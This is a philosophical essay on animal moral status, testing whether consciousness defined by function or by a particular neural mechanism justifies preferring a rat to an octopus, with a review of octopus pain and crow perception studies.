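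His argument relies on the fact that we can wrong people without making them worse off. If you hacked into someone's bank account and improved her investments, you would wrong her even though you made her richer. It would also be wrong to slip undetectable meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if she was vegan for the animals' sake rather than her own. If such actions are wrong because they violate autonomy, Mogensen sees no reason they should be wrong only when the victim is capable of welfare. He does think we would have less reason to help Artemis achieve her goals, since success would not benefit her.

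It is less clear that autonomy can replace consciousness. Mogensen is inclined to think autonomy requires consciousness, because autonomy requires rational beliefs and conscious perception seems to be what justifies our beliefs about the world. He suggests that if your experience suddenly stopped, it would be irrational to remain just as confident that there was a desk in front of you. Geoffrey Lee's aliens are a possible counterexample. Their perceptual beliefs could be as reliable as ours and connect to their other states in similar ways, so it is not obvious why those beliefs would be less justified.

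Mogensen thinks that many animals lack autonomy, the ability to govern themselves by rational reflection, and have moral status only because they can be better or worse off. Rats and octopuses both seem likely to be among these animals, so autonomy also gives the vet no reason to prefer either.

In *Consciousness ain't all that*, Levy (2024) argues more broadly that we should take seriously the view that moral status depends on functional properties. Levy thinks many defences of the moral importance of consciousness are circular and can't explain why moral status seems to differ both between and within species. On this view, consciousness may be sufficient for some moral value, but it may not be necessary and may contribute relatively little to how much a being matters.

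A vet who accepted Levy's view would compare what the two animals' minds can do. If one of them had a richer memory or planned further ahead, she might give its interests more weight. She could treat N as a reason to give the rat's interests more weight only if N was evidence of what the rat's mind can do.

### The case for consciousness

Andrew Lee's claim that no non-conscious thing clearly has interests directly challenges these proposals. For example, we may say that a company wants to enter a new market, but few people think we should help it for its own sake. If a behavioural account of desire implies that we should, most people would see that as a reason to reject the account or to deny that such desires matter.

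But Andrew Lee's point has less force against the octopus, because he treats it as widely accepted that octopuses have interests. If neuroscientists somehow established that consciousness is N, the octopus would be a non-conscious being that most people had always thought had interests. Some people would decide that it has no interests after all, while others would conclude, with Geoffrey Lee, that they had never cared about consciousness in this narrow sense.

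Chalmers's judgement that we should save one conscious human before five zombies seems to show that consciousness makes an enormous difference. But materialists think zombies are impossible. They could accept that a human would matter more than a zombie if zombies were possible, but deny that this tells us how to treat any being that could exist. A test that materialists could accept would compare a human with a being that had F but lacked N. Few people would be confident that this being was a zombie, and Chalmers would not be, given his argument about silicon chips.

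Derek Parfit expressed the conviction behind these examples in a passage that Geoffrey Lee discusses. Parfit argued that it can be an empty question whether a person would survive a strange event such as teletransportation, because we could know everything that happened without knowing the answer. But he found it incredible that the same could be true of consciousness. He thought that a writhing, injured insect or alien is either in great pain or an unfeeling machine, and that these are different possibilities.

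Lee thinks a materialist must regard this as a mistake. But, as with Papineau's argument, someone who shares Parfit's conviction can doubt materialism instead. Mogensen mentions this option himself and notes that only about half of philosophers accept or lean towards a standard materialist theory of the mind.

### Do the alternatives avoid indeterminacy?

Replacing consciousness is appealing partly because it might be easier to tell which beings have preferences or other functional capacities. But as Dung points out, these alternatives have borderline cases too. A simple animal might have states that are neither clearly preferences nor clearly reflexes, and a child doesn't become capable of rational reflection at a precise moment.

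These borderline cases are a much smaller problem than the indeterminacy that Papineau describes. If we define a preference by what it does in a mind, an animal that clearly has the right functional organisation has preferences, whatever its neurons are like, so the octopus's lack of N would not make it a borderline case. We would also have less need to find out exactly what the word "preference" refers to, because we could describe several functional properties and ask which of them matter. And if moral status comes in degrees, as it might on Levy's view, a slight difference in an animal's abilities need only slightly change how much its interests count.

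The behavioural account of desire avoids Papineau's problem entirely, but it implausibly implies that companies have desires. Mogensen's account fits our judgements about welfare better because it requires affective states, but it avoids the problem less clearly because nobody yet knows what all affective states have in common. In the interview, he says we are pointing at a group of states that seem to belong together, such as emotions, moods and pains, while scientists try to find out what unites them. In humans, these states presumably share both functional and neural properties. If "affect" refers to whatever they have in common, there might be no fact about whether it refers to a function that octopuses share or a mechanism that only mammals have.

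This version of the problem may be easier to solve. The concept of affect need not come only from introspection, so scientists could define it by its effects on learning, attention and choice, and the rest of us could defer to them. But they might find two equally useful definitions, only one of which included octopuses. The vet would then have to decide which kind of affect matters morally, and the fact that mammals have one kind would not be enough to justify choosing it.

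If autonomy requires consciousness, as Mogensen suspects, the same problem arises for autonomy. There would be no fact about whether an alien with F but without N was autonomous, however well it reasoned about what to do.

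## Whether an alien reasoner's parallel argument defeats the priority

A being with F but without N might also ask how much humans matter. Birch imagines a bird species that one day becomes as capable of introspection and ethical thought as we are. The birds form concepts of their own experiences, and then a general concept for such states. Birch calls what this concept refers to "consciousness\*", to avoid assuming it is the same property as consciousness. The birds come to think consciousness\* is very important in ethics.

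If type-B materialism is true, the birds' concept is indeterminate for the same reason as ours. The states a bird applies it to have both F and N\*, the mechanism that carries out F in bird brains. Nothing about how the birds use the concept makes it refer to one of these rather than the other. Humans have F but lack N\*, so there is no fact about whether we are conscious\*, just as there is no fact about whether the octopus is conscious in the vet's sense.

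Birch's bird follows the most permissive of his four rules, which allows either reading as long as the reasoner applies it consistently. The bird chooses N\*, so it treats every being without N\* as non-conscious and gives mammals, including humans, no more priority than it would give a clearly non-conscious being that behaved like them. A human vet who used the same rule to choose N could not accuse the bird of breaking the rule.

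The rules that favour clear cases are worse for us, because they leave the bird no choice. Suppose that sparrows have F and share N\* with the bird. Under absolute priority, the bird would have to ease a sparrow's mild discomfort before rescuing any number of humans. With a determinacy multiplier of 10, it would have to save one sparrow rather than nine humans facing the same harm. A human who applied the same multiplier would have to save one rat rather than nine of the reflective birds, even though the birds can discuss ethics.

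| Being | Mechanism for F | By the human concept | By the birds' concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rat | N | Clear case | No fact of the matter |
| Reflective bird, sparrow | N\* | No fact of the matter | Clear case |
| Octopus | Another mechanism | No fact of the matter | No fact of the matter |

Whether the rat gets priority over the octopus depends on who is giving the dose. A reflective bird in the vet's place would have no reason of this kind to treat the rat first, since neither animal is a clear case under the bird's concept.

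### Why Birch stops at unease

Birch treats the bird's argument as a reason for caution, not as a refutation. He says that the prospect of such reasoning "should give us pause before devaluing non-mammals". He describes type-B materialists as stuck between denying that determinacy has any ethical significance and accepting taxonomic chauvinism. If he thought the bird had shown chauvinism to be false, he could have told them to reject it.

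His caution is reasonable, because unease is poor evidence by itself. Some of it may be self-interest, since people don't want to rank below a sparrow, and they can feel uneasy even about a fair rule when it is about to disadvantage them. An argument against the priority should convince someone with nothing at stake, such as a Martian vet whose brain carries out F in yet another way.

### The parallel argument in steps

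We can build a stronger argument from Birch's example that does not depend on how anyone feels about it:

1. The only reason to give beings with N priority over other beings with F is that N carries out F in us.
2. The birds have the same kind of reason to give priority to beings with N\*, because N\* carries out F in them.
3. Nothing else about N and N\* makes one a better basis for priority than the other.
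4. Each priority is supposed to hold for every agent alike, so the two cannot both be correct.
5. If equally strong reasons of the same kind support claims that cannot both be correct, neither reason is enough to justify its claim.
6. So the fact that N carries out F in us does not justify giving priority to beings with N.

The parallel argument leaves the priority unsupported but does not show that it is false. If two equally reliable witnesses name different culprits, a jury should not convict either person on that testimony, though one of them may be guilty. The Martian vet might go further and ask why sharing a mechanism with the speaker was ever a reason for priority. A witness's testimony counts because she saw the crime, but it is much harder to say why a mechanism should be more valuable because it is in the speaker's own head.

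The argument also works if no such birds ever exist. Moruzzi and Volpe, in *Interworld Disagreement*, discuss whether someone in the actual world can disagree with a counterpart in a merely possible one. We don't have to settle that, because step 4 is about whether two claims could both be correct, and we can answer that without finding anyone to defend the other claim. Philosophers often test an inference in this way, by imagining a case of the same form and asking whether they would accept its conclusion.

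### Is N special after all?

A defender of the priority could reject step 3 by saying that N has a feature N\* lacks. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that mammalian neurons make pain more intense or make it last longer in memory. Mammals would then suffer more from the same injury, which would be a good reason to treat them first. The birds could examine the same evidence and agree. But if the evidence showed that N\* made pain more intense, we would have to treat the sparrow first. Someone who accepts both conclusions gives priority to intense pain and cares about N only as a cause of it.

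A defender of the priority might instead follow Block in thinking that there is a fact about whether consciousness is F or N. If it is N, then only beings with N feel anything, which is a better reason for the priority than the one in step 1. But the bird could hold the corresponding view, that consciousness\* is N\* and that only beings with N\* feel\* anything. It would be as sincere as we are, and could be as confident about its own experience. So our confidence in our own experience can't show that we have picked the right mechanism. The defender needs scientific or philosophical evidence that experience depends on N, and the biological theories that would supply it mostly tie experience to mechanisms that birds and octopuses also have.

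Papineau's view leaves no room for this escape, because it implies that there is no fact for such evidence to reveal.

### Could each side be right to favour its own?

Step 4 assumes that the priority is agent-neutral. If it is agent-relative, humans may favour beings with N and birds may favour beings with N\*, much as Nozick thought that members of each species might favour their own. The bird's reasoning then doesn't count against ours, because each of us can accept what the other does.

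However, a human who defends the priority by appealing to loyalty must accept the same reasoning from other species. If a surgeon who is a bird treats a sparrow's sprained wing before a child's slightly worse sprain, the child's parents can be upset but can't say that the surgeon weighed the two cases wrongly. Anyone who appeals to loyalty also gives up the claim that their own kind has a higher moral status.

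Favouring one's own kind can also leave both kinds worse off. Suppose a human vet can spare a rat 10 units of pain or a sparrow 12, while a bird vet in another town can spare a sparrow 10 units or a rat 12. Each vet gives its own kind's pain 50 percent more weight. The human therefore counts the rat's pain as 15 and treats the rat, and the bird likewise treats the sparrow. Rats and sparrows are each spared 10 units, but each would have been spared 12 if neither vet had favoured its own kind. Both vets would therefore help their own kind more by agreeing not to act on their preference. A smaller preference would avoid the problem in this case. With 10 percent extra weight, each vet would count its own kind's pain as 11 and treat the other animal.

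### Do humans and birds disagree at all?

Perhaps humans and birds are talking about different things. If so, a human who says that rats are clearly conscious and a bird who says that rats are not clearly conscious\* are both right. They don't contradict each other, just as an English speaker who says that a gift is welcome doesn't contradict a German speaker who says that *Gift*, which means poison, is not.

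Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a well-known objection to a similar claim about moral words. Their target was a form of naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, naturalists need to explain how moral words refer to anything. They might say that "right" refers to whichever natural property regulates our practices of praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, an act is right when it maximises happiness.

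Horgan and Timmons then imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where a different property regulates praise and blame. On the naturalist's account, the word "right" refers to something different there. *Moral Kombat* illustrates this with Sonya, who says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, from Outworld, who says that they are not. If "wrong" refers to different properties when each of them uses it, Kano hasn't denied what Sonya said. But they plainly seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that the naturalist's account is mistaken.

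Philosophers dispute whether this argument succeeds. Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that it fails against the version of moral realism that Horgan and Timmons targeted. David Copp looked for other ways around it, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that his attempts only made the naturalist's difficulties more obvious.

The parallel argument assumes less than Horgan and Timmons do. "Conscious" isn't a moral word, so we can agree that humans and birds use it to refer to different things. Their conflict is about who should get the dose. If "should" means the same to both, the human's claim that the rat should come first contradicts the bird's claim that the sparrow should.

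A defender might reply that the birds also mean something different by "should", but there would still be only one dose. Traditionally, people were thought to disagree only if their beliefs clash, but some philosophers now think that a clash between desires, intentions or plans is enough (*It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can usually restate a disagreement about what to do as one about whether "we should do X" is true, but people who disagree about what to do also have to choose. On the wider view, then, the human and the bird disagree even if their moral words differ in meaning.

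But incompatible plans are not enough for step 4, since two chess players have incompatible plans and neither is making a mistake. If "should" means "should by human standards" in one claim and "should by bird standards" in the other, both claims can be true. The defender then escapes the argument by making her priority relative to a community, so she can't expect a Martian vet to share it.

The two concepts could also merge. Suppose humans and birds live together for centuries and come to share a single word for the experiences of both. All the states they apply it to have F, but only the human states have N and only the bird states have N\*. Birch thinks a type-B materialist can say little more about our own concept than that it refers to whatever its users reliably track with it. If the same is true of the shared word, it could refer to F but not to N or N\* alone. It would then apply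 to octopus states that have F, unless it referred instead to the rather contrived property of having either N or N\*.

This would not show that consciousness had been F all along, because humans would first have had to accept the birds' reports as reports of consciousness, and Papineau's silicon doppelganger case shows that they would not have to. Still, it would be strange if an octopus's claim to an anaesthetic depended on whether humans had ever talked at length with some birds.

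### Whose clear cases count?

The most promising reply is to reject step 1. The vet could say that she favours beings because they are determinately conscious, whatever mechanism makes them so, and that she has never favoured N for being ours. We should expect her to keep a promise she definitely made before one she may or may not have made, and she is applying the same principle to animals.

Her rule has to specify whose concept determines which cases are clear. If it is always the human concept, the birds can propose a rule that always uses theirs, and the parallel argument starts again. If each thinker is to use its own concept, humans and birds can follow the same rule but will have to favour different animals, which makes the priority agent-relative. The priority also rests on an odd relation. A mother can explain why it matters that a child is hers, but it is less obvious why a vet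 should care that a rat's brain resembles the brains from which people formed one of their concepts.

She could broaden the priority by counting a being as a clear case if it falls clearly under at least one reflective species' concept. Rats and sparrows would both qualify if the reflective birds existed. Octopuses would qualify only if some octopuses started to reflect on their own experience and formed a concept that clearly covered the rest. An ordinary octopus's pain would then matter more because other octopuses had formed that concept. If merely possible reflective species were enough, any animal with F would count as a clear case, since we can imagine a reflective species with its mechanism. She could instead require a clear case to fall under every reflective species' concept, but the human concept would exclude sparrows and the birds' would exclude rats, so neither would get priority.

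The original principle seemed so plausible because it makes sense for promises. When someone promises to bring a bower bird something blue, the word "blue" helps to create the obligation, so it is reasonable to ask what the word clearly applies to. But the vet owes the rat an anaesthetic because of what the injury does to it, not because of the word "conscious", which she only uses to describe that effect.

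This reply is not decisive. A defender could say that consciousness matters, and that this is a basic moral truth we can state only with our own concept. She would then be entitled to treat clear cases of consciousness as clear cases of what matters. But the birds can say the same about consciousness\*, and she has no further reason to give them.

### Arbitrary reasons and contingent origins

The objection that we would favour N\* if we had evolved from birds is about where our belief came from, so it needs to be assessed separately.

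Not every explanation of a belief counts against it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. By contrast, "you only think that because you are a mammal" gives a cause that seems to offer no support.

Philosophers call an explanation "debunking" if learning it takes away our justification for a belief. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, explains this in terms of defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief we would otherwise be justified in holding. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater casts doubt on how we formed it. For example, someone who finds that a laboratory has doctored its results should stop relying on them, even if their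 conclusion might still be true.

Many debunking arguments in ethics appeal to natural selection. Sharon Street, for instance, argues that evolution has influenced our values so heavily that, if moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Mogensen thinks that arguments fail if they are based on the claim that moral truth is irrelevant to natural selection. He proposes that a successful debunking argument would instead show that our moral outlook reflects accidents of ancestry, which he calls phyletic contingency.

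His model is the whale's tail, which is horizontal, while a fish's is vertical. The difference comes from ancestry, not from a horizontal tail working better where whales live. Whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and evolution adapted that movement for swimming. A preference for N seems a good candidate for the same kind of explanation. Our concept of consciousness covers N because the animals that learned to reflect on their experience happened to be primates. If they had been crows, the concept would have covered N\* instead.

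Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, discusses the unease people feel when they learn that a belief depends on arbitrary features of their background. He argues that if learning this gives them a reason to revise the belief, it is because of the significance of disagreement. On this view, the whale's history would matter to ethics only if it led us to notice others who might reasonably have believed something else.

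Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, objects that evolution doesn't produce the kind of disagreement that should shake our confidence in our moral beliefs. He discusses Darwin's suggestion that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Klenk argues that people whose evolution differed only slightly from ours would live much like some known human society and share our most basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is usually bad. Creatures as different as the bees would disagree with us about basic matters, but they would also have different moral intuitions. Klenk counts intuitions as evidence, so the bees would have different evidence from ours and would not be our "epistemic peers", people who have equally good evidence and assess it equally well.

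The reflective birds are a remote possibility, so Klenk could say that they are not our peers either. They introspect on states with N\* rather than N. But this difference doesn't help a defender of N. The bees have an intuition in favour of killing their brothers, whereas neither we nor the birds have an intuition about neural mechanisms, and neither of us can learn by introspection whether F or the mechanism is what matters. We can't protect our evidence for N from the birds' disagreement if we have none.

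The parallel argument is stronger without the appeal to contingency, because a belief can have a contingent origin and still have excellent support. Someone may believe in continental drift only because she happened to take a geology course. She would have believed otherwise if she had been born in 1800, but that gives her no reason to abandon the belief. A reason can also be arbitrary without being contingent. Suppose that reflective thought could arise only in brains with N, so that crows could never have become philosophers. Our preference for N would no longer be an accident of which animals learned to reflect, but "N is the mechanism in our heads" would be no better as a reason for giving an octopus lower priority.

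### Does the argument prove too much?

If a bird can undermine our preference for N by reversing it, perhaps some other creature can do the same to our preference for F. Suppose F is entry to a global workspace, and a colony of marine organisms has learned to reason without one. Its members pass signals only to their neighbours, and the colony slowly settles on answers. Call the property shared by its reflective states G. The colony forms a concept of "that sort of state" and decides that beings with G deserve priority over beings with F. If its argument is as good as ours, we seem to have no reason to give an octopus with F priority over a plant without it.

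The same worry applies to almost any value, because we can imagine an alien that holds the opposite one. According to Klenk, if merely possible disagreement were always enough to defeat a belief, nobody would be justified in believing anything. Suppose two experts disagree and suspend judgement, then find independent evidence that should settle the matter. A third expert might have rejected that evidence, so they have to suspend judgement about it too, and the same happens with any further evidence they find. An argument against taxonomic chauvinism that had this result would be worthless.

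But the parallel argument requires an opponent who has *our own reason* with the roles exchanged. We can test for this by restating the reason without mentioning whose it is. "N carries out F in us" fails the test, because without "in us" it is equally true of N\*. "Pain is bad for the one who feels it" passes. An alien that cared nothing about pain would disagree with this, but it wouldn't be offering the same reason in reverse. Darwin's bees disagree with us in this way too. We may still have to decide what to make of their disagreement, but the parallel argument isn't a reason to give up our view.

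Preferring beings with F to beings with nothing like it also passes the test. Because of its F, the octopus can remember its injury, learn from it and give up food to avoid another. A plant without F or anything similar can do none of these things. These are ways an injury can matter to an animal, and we can describe them without mentioning humans, and the marine colony could check all this for itself.

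Whether F should take priority over G is a harder question. If we describe F very broadly, as making information available for memory and choice, then anything that reasons about ethics must have F, and the colony is impossible. But this doesn't explain why F matters. Every reasoner also takes up space, and nobody concludes that taking up space matters morally. If we describe F more narrowly, as a workspace of a particular kind, the colony may well lack it.

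In that case, we should compare what F and G do. If G also makes the colony remember injuries and struggle to avoid them, we have no good reason to rank it below F. Geoffrey Lee reached much the same conclusion about his aliens. If G does nothing like this, we can give F priority for a reason that doesn't depend on F being ours. So the argument extends beyond neurons, but only to cases where our only reason for giving something priority is that it is ours.

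This reply raises a problem for type-B materialists. They think we pick out consciousness by attending to our own states, and Birch allows that there may be no deeper explanation of why consciously felt interests matter. The basic moral claim may then be something like "states like *this* matter", which does refer to us. If the bird makes the same claim about its own states, its claim doesn't simply conflict with ours, because F is present in the states we are each attending to. There may be no such overlap between our states and the colony's. A type-B materialist can break the deadlock with the colony only by explaining in functional terms why F is important, and that explanation may no longer need the word "conscious".

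### Which kinds of priority survive

The argument most damages absolute priority and the determinacy multiplier when we use them to compare animals that we know have F. Both are supposed to govern how every agent weighs the animals' interests, but they depend on a concept that humans formed from their own case.

The argument has less force against the permissive rule, which allows the vet to choose N without claiming that N is the correct choice. The rule can therefore allow the bird to choose N\* as well, so step 4 does not apply. This may be why Birch, who introduces the bird while discussing that rule, speaks of unease. But the example still gives someone following the rule a reason to choose F, because F is the only one of the three readings that humans and birds could both adopt. If they did, they would agree about the rat, the sparrow and the octopus.

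A preference based on evidence also survives. A vet who treats N as evidence of F can be more confident about rats, and a bird can be more confident about sparrows for a similar reason. Two patients may likewise reasonably trust different doctors because each knows only the one who cured her. If the vet and the bird shared their evidence, their levels of confidence should move closer together.

The vet may also keep some modest loyalty to her own kind, if loyalty can extend as far as a rat, and treat the rat when the two injuries are exactly equal. If consciousness is F, either choice is acceptable in an exact tie, so a slight reason is enough to decide it. But she should be careful about making this a policy. Over a hundred such ties, always choosing the rat would leave every octopus untreated, while tossing a coin would get the dose to about fifty of them, with no more pain overall if consciousness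 is F.

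## Which animals share our mechanisms and which may share only their function

In the vet's case, neuroscientists know that the octopus has F and lacks N. Nobody knows this for certain about any real animal. If every real animal with F also had N, no vet would have to choose between an animal with both and an animal with only F, and the dispute about taxonomic chauvinism would concern only imaginary creatures.

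### Why only mammals might have N

Birch expects only mammals to have N because the evidence links consciousness to the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. On one hypothesis he mentions, conscious states are patterns of activity linking the neocortex with the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, and they depend on pyramidal neurons in the neocortex's fifth layer. Birds, fish and octopuses have no neocortex, so if they have F, some other structure must perform it.

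In 2014, Dehaene suggested, as an expectation rather than a finding, that many birds and fish might also have a workspace. He was appealing to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Birds and bats both fly, for example, but birds use feathers and bats use skin stretched between their fingers. If a workspace helps an animal choose well, it might have evolved several times, from different brain tissue.

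Convergent evolution can also produce the same mechanism twice. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, but both use a lens to focus an image on a retina. However, the light-sensitive cells in an octopus's retina face the incoming light, while ours face away from it. Whether the two eyes share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail we include in describing it, and the same is true of brains.

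### Injured octopuses

Robyn Crook (2021) ran the pygmy octopus experiment that Birch cites, adapting a standard test of pain in mammals. The tank had a chamber at each end, one with spotted walls and the other with striped walls. Each octopus first explored the tank for 15 minutes while a camera recorded which chamber it preferred. The next day, Crook injected eight octopuses with dilute acetic acid and seven with salt water, under the skin of one arm, and confined each to its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Five or six hours later, all of them could move freely around the tank. The octopuses injected with acid now avoided the chamber they had preferred, while those injected with salt water showed no change.

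The octopuses that received acid also groomed the injured spot with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and stripped off a small patch of skin. An octopus's arms do much of their own processing, so an arm might react to an injury while sending little information about it to the brain. Crook therefore recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The acid produced activity there that lasted more than half an hour, and the local anaesthetic lidocaine quickly stopped it.

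In a second experiment, octopuses received acid before being placed in the chamber they initially preferred, then lidocaine before being placed in the other one. They came to prefer the second chamber. Octopuses without the acid injury developed no such preference, so the drug did not seem to be pleasant in itself. Crook concluded that the injured animals found pain relief rewarding.

However, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, Schnell and colleagues pointed out that the octopus experiment lacked an important control group. No octopuses received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. Such octopuses might have moved to the other chamber just as often, to avoid the one where they had been in pain. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* did compare animals given acid alone with animals given acid and lidocaine, but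 it tested grooming, not where the cuttlefish chose to go.

The criticism doesn't affect the first experiment, which gives some evidence that octopuses have F. The octopuses used information about the injury to learn about a place, and this influenced a choice they made hours later. The evidence is weaker if F is a global workspace, because a more specialised learning system might produce the same avoidance.

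Schnell and colleagues also reviewed the evidence on cephalopods against eight neural and behavioural criteria for sentience. Octopuses met seven, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. The lower scores reflect a lack of research, since the reviewers were not confident that any of these groups had failed a criterion. The scores therefore don't show that squid are about half as likely as octopuses to be sentient.

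### Crows that report a faint square

Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert tested two carrion crows for *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). As Güntürkün (2021) explains in *The conscious crow*, a grey square appeared on a screen in half of the trials, sometimes so faint that the crows detected it only about half the time. After a 2.5-second delay, a red or blue cue appeared. A crow that had seen a square had to respond to red but not to blue, and a crow that had seen nothing had to do the opposite. The crow therefore had to remember during the delay whether it had seen a square, but it couldn't yet prepare a movement.

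Nieder and his colleagues recorded from 488 neurons in the crows' nidopallium caudolaterale, a region with a role similar to that of the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Of these, 262 responded selectively during the task. Some fired when the square appeared, and their activity depended on its brightness. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted the crow's answer, even when the crow wrongly reported a square. The researchers argue that this activity is a marker of consciousness in birds.

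Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the crows reported a decision about what was on the screen, not an experience, and could have made that decision without feeling anything. Neuroscientists have found similar activity in other species without calling it a sign of consciousness. Gutfreund adds that if such activity were enough to show consciousness, we would have to say that every animal that acts on uncertain information is conscious, because its choices must be represented somewhere in its brain.

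These objections are strong, but they don't weaken the evidence for F. Gutfreund himself accepts that the neurons represent something the crow uses to control its behaviour. The crows held information about a faint square in memory and applied whichever of two rules was required, which is the kind of availability that F involves. Birch's argument requires only that some birds have F, not that F is enough for consciousness.

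The recordings come from a single region, so they can't show that the information spread across the crow's brain, as the workspace theory requires. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, say that three leading theories of consciousness could each explain the results. But there is separate anatomical evidence for a workspace. A map of connections in the pigeon forebrain shows a few densely connected hubs linked to many specialised areas, much as in mammals, and the NCL is the largest hub.

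### How bird and mammal forebrains develop

The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 320 million years ago. In the University of Tübingen's announcement of the crow study, *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*, Nieder says conscious perception may have arisen in that ancestor or evolved separately in birds and mammals. If it arose in the ancestor, both groups may have inherited the mechanism too, and N could be much older than mammals.

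Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared the pallium in chicks, mice and geckos. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterparts in birds and reptiles. In all three animals, sensory information passes through three kinds of excitatory neuron, which make other neurons more likely to fire. The first receives signals from the thalamus, the second combines them and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

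Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected embryos or pregnant mothers with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, to tell when each kind of neuron developed. In mice, the neurons that combine signals form last. In one of the two main chick circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. This chick circuit also grows from a different part of the embryonic forebrain than the mouse circuit does. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce all three kinds of neuron, while the chick circuit needs at least two stem cells in different places. They conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, though they accept that their methods can't rule out a common origin.

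Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, use very similar sets of genes in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons do not. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports a similar pattern in chickens, mice and reptiles, except that excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus have changed little.

One similarity between excitatory neurons in birds and mammals may matter for N. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compares the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. By this measure, neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the bird forebrain, are most like neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Those layers include layer 5, which, according to one hypothesis, contains the neurons that consciousness depends on. But Nieder and his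 colleagues recorded from a different region, and cells that control their genes in similar ways may still do different jobs.

The findings about development are stronger evidence about ancestry than about how the adult brain works. Circuits that develop differently can still work the same way in adults, so birds might have N even if their circuits evolved separately from those of mammals. The differences between adult excitatory neurons in birds and mammals are stronger evidence against birds having N, because these neurons carry signals from one stage of the circuit to the next.

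### Fish and insects

There is less evidence about fish and insects. Maldarelli and Güntürkün discuss a proposal that the workspace of early vertebrates was in the counterpart of the hippocampus, and that other regions took over as mammals and birds evolved. If this is right, fish and mammals could have inherited F from the same ancestor and still have different mechanisms for it. But the proposal is based on comparative anatomy and doesn't show that any living fish has a workspace.

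Güntürkün says that researchers are increasingly finding networks in invertebrates that could produce the activity the workspace theory describes. He suggests that consciousness in its most basic form might simply help an animal keep track of what currently matters. Some insects also seem to switch between two ways of perceiving an ambiguous stimulus, as people do with a drawing of a cube that seems to flip direction. These findings make it reasonable to look for F in insects, but they are much weaker evidence than the crows' performance.

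Many scientists and philosophers have nevertheless endorsed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. According to Gutfreund, the declaration affirms strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and treats it as plausible in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Gutfreund disagrees because he thinks science can't show whether any animal is conscious. People on both sides can agree that we should find out what these animals' brains do.

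### At what level is a mechanism the same?

Whether crows share our mechanism depends on the level at which we describe it. In each row of the table, we assume that N is a mechanism at that row's level.

| Level of description | Birds compared with mammals | Do birds have N? |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory cell types | Most types are the same | Largely yes |
| Excitatory cell types | Most types outside the hippocampal regions differ | Largely no |
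| Sensory circuits | Both have three stages, layers and columns | Yes |
| Prefrontal region | The NCL has a similar role but no layers | No |
| Large-scale network | Both have a few hubs linked to many specialised areas | Yes |

Whether birds share our mechanisms can depend on the part of the brain, as the rows about circuits and the prefrontal region show. Researchers have found cortex-like layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird forebrain, but the NCL, the prefrontal-like region, consists of clusters of neurons. It also develops from a different part of the embryo than the neocortex does, according to *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*. Maldarelli and Güntürkün infer that if the NCL helps to make birds conscious, consciousness doesn't require layered tissue. They suspect that the large-scale network matters more.

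All five descriptions can be true of the same crow. Biologists choose a level according to what they want to explain. Someone studying epilepsy may compare cell types, while someone studying how brain regions communicate may compare networks. To explain consciousness, we would need to choose the level that produces it. But every healthy human brain has all five levels, so Papineau's problem about F and N also arises between different versions of N.

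The level at which we define N can determine which animal a vet should treat. Suppose she gives animals with N five times as much weight as other animals with F, and a crow's injury is slightly worse than a rat's. If N is a network of hubs, both animals have it and she should treat the crow. If N is a type of excitatory neuron that rats have and crows lack, she should treat the rat.

A more detailed description of N could exclude the rat as well. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch mentions theories that link consciousness to the granular prefrontal cortex, a region that anatomists usually say primates have and rodents lack. If N includes this region, the rat has no more claim to priority than the octopus. But if N is signalling by both electrical and chemical means, as Block suggests, the octopus has N too. The vet could therefore move the boundary from primates to nearly all animals by changing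 the description of N, without learning anything new about the animals.

The vet might say that N should include only the details that F depends on. This would exclude details such as the colour of brain tissue, but it doesn't settle whether to include cell types or layers. In a rat, F may depend on layered cortex, since damage to those layers could disrupt it, while a crow may perform F without them. The vet will include the layers if she asks what F requires in a rat, but not if she asks what it requires in any animal. By asking about the rat, she assumes the mammalian standard she was supposed to justify.

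### Michel's circularity problem

Even if everyone agreed on a level, it would be hard to test whether pain can have more than one neural mechanism. As Birch explains, Matthias Michel (2019) argued in *Fish and Microchips* that any such test is circular. We would need to find an animal that feels pain but has a different mechanism from ours. A fish might qualify, but to know whether it feels pain, we would first have to know whether a different mechanism can produce pain.

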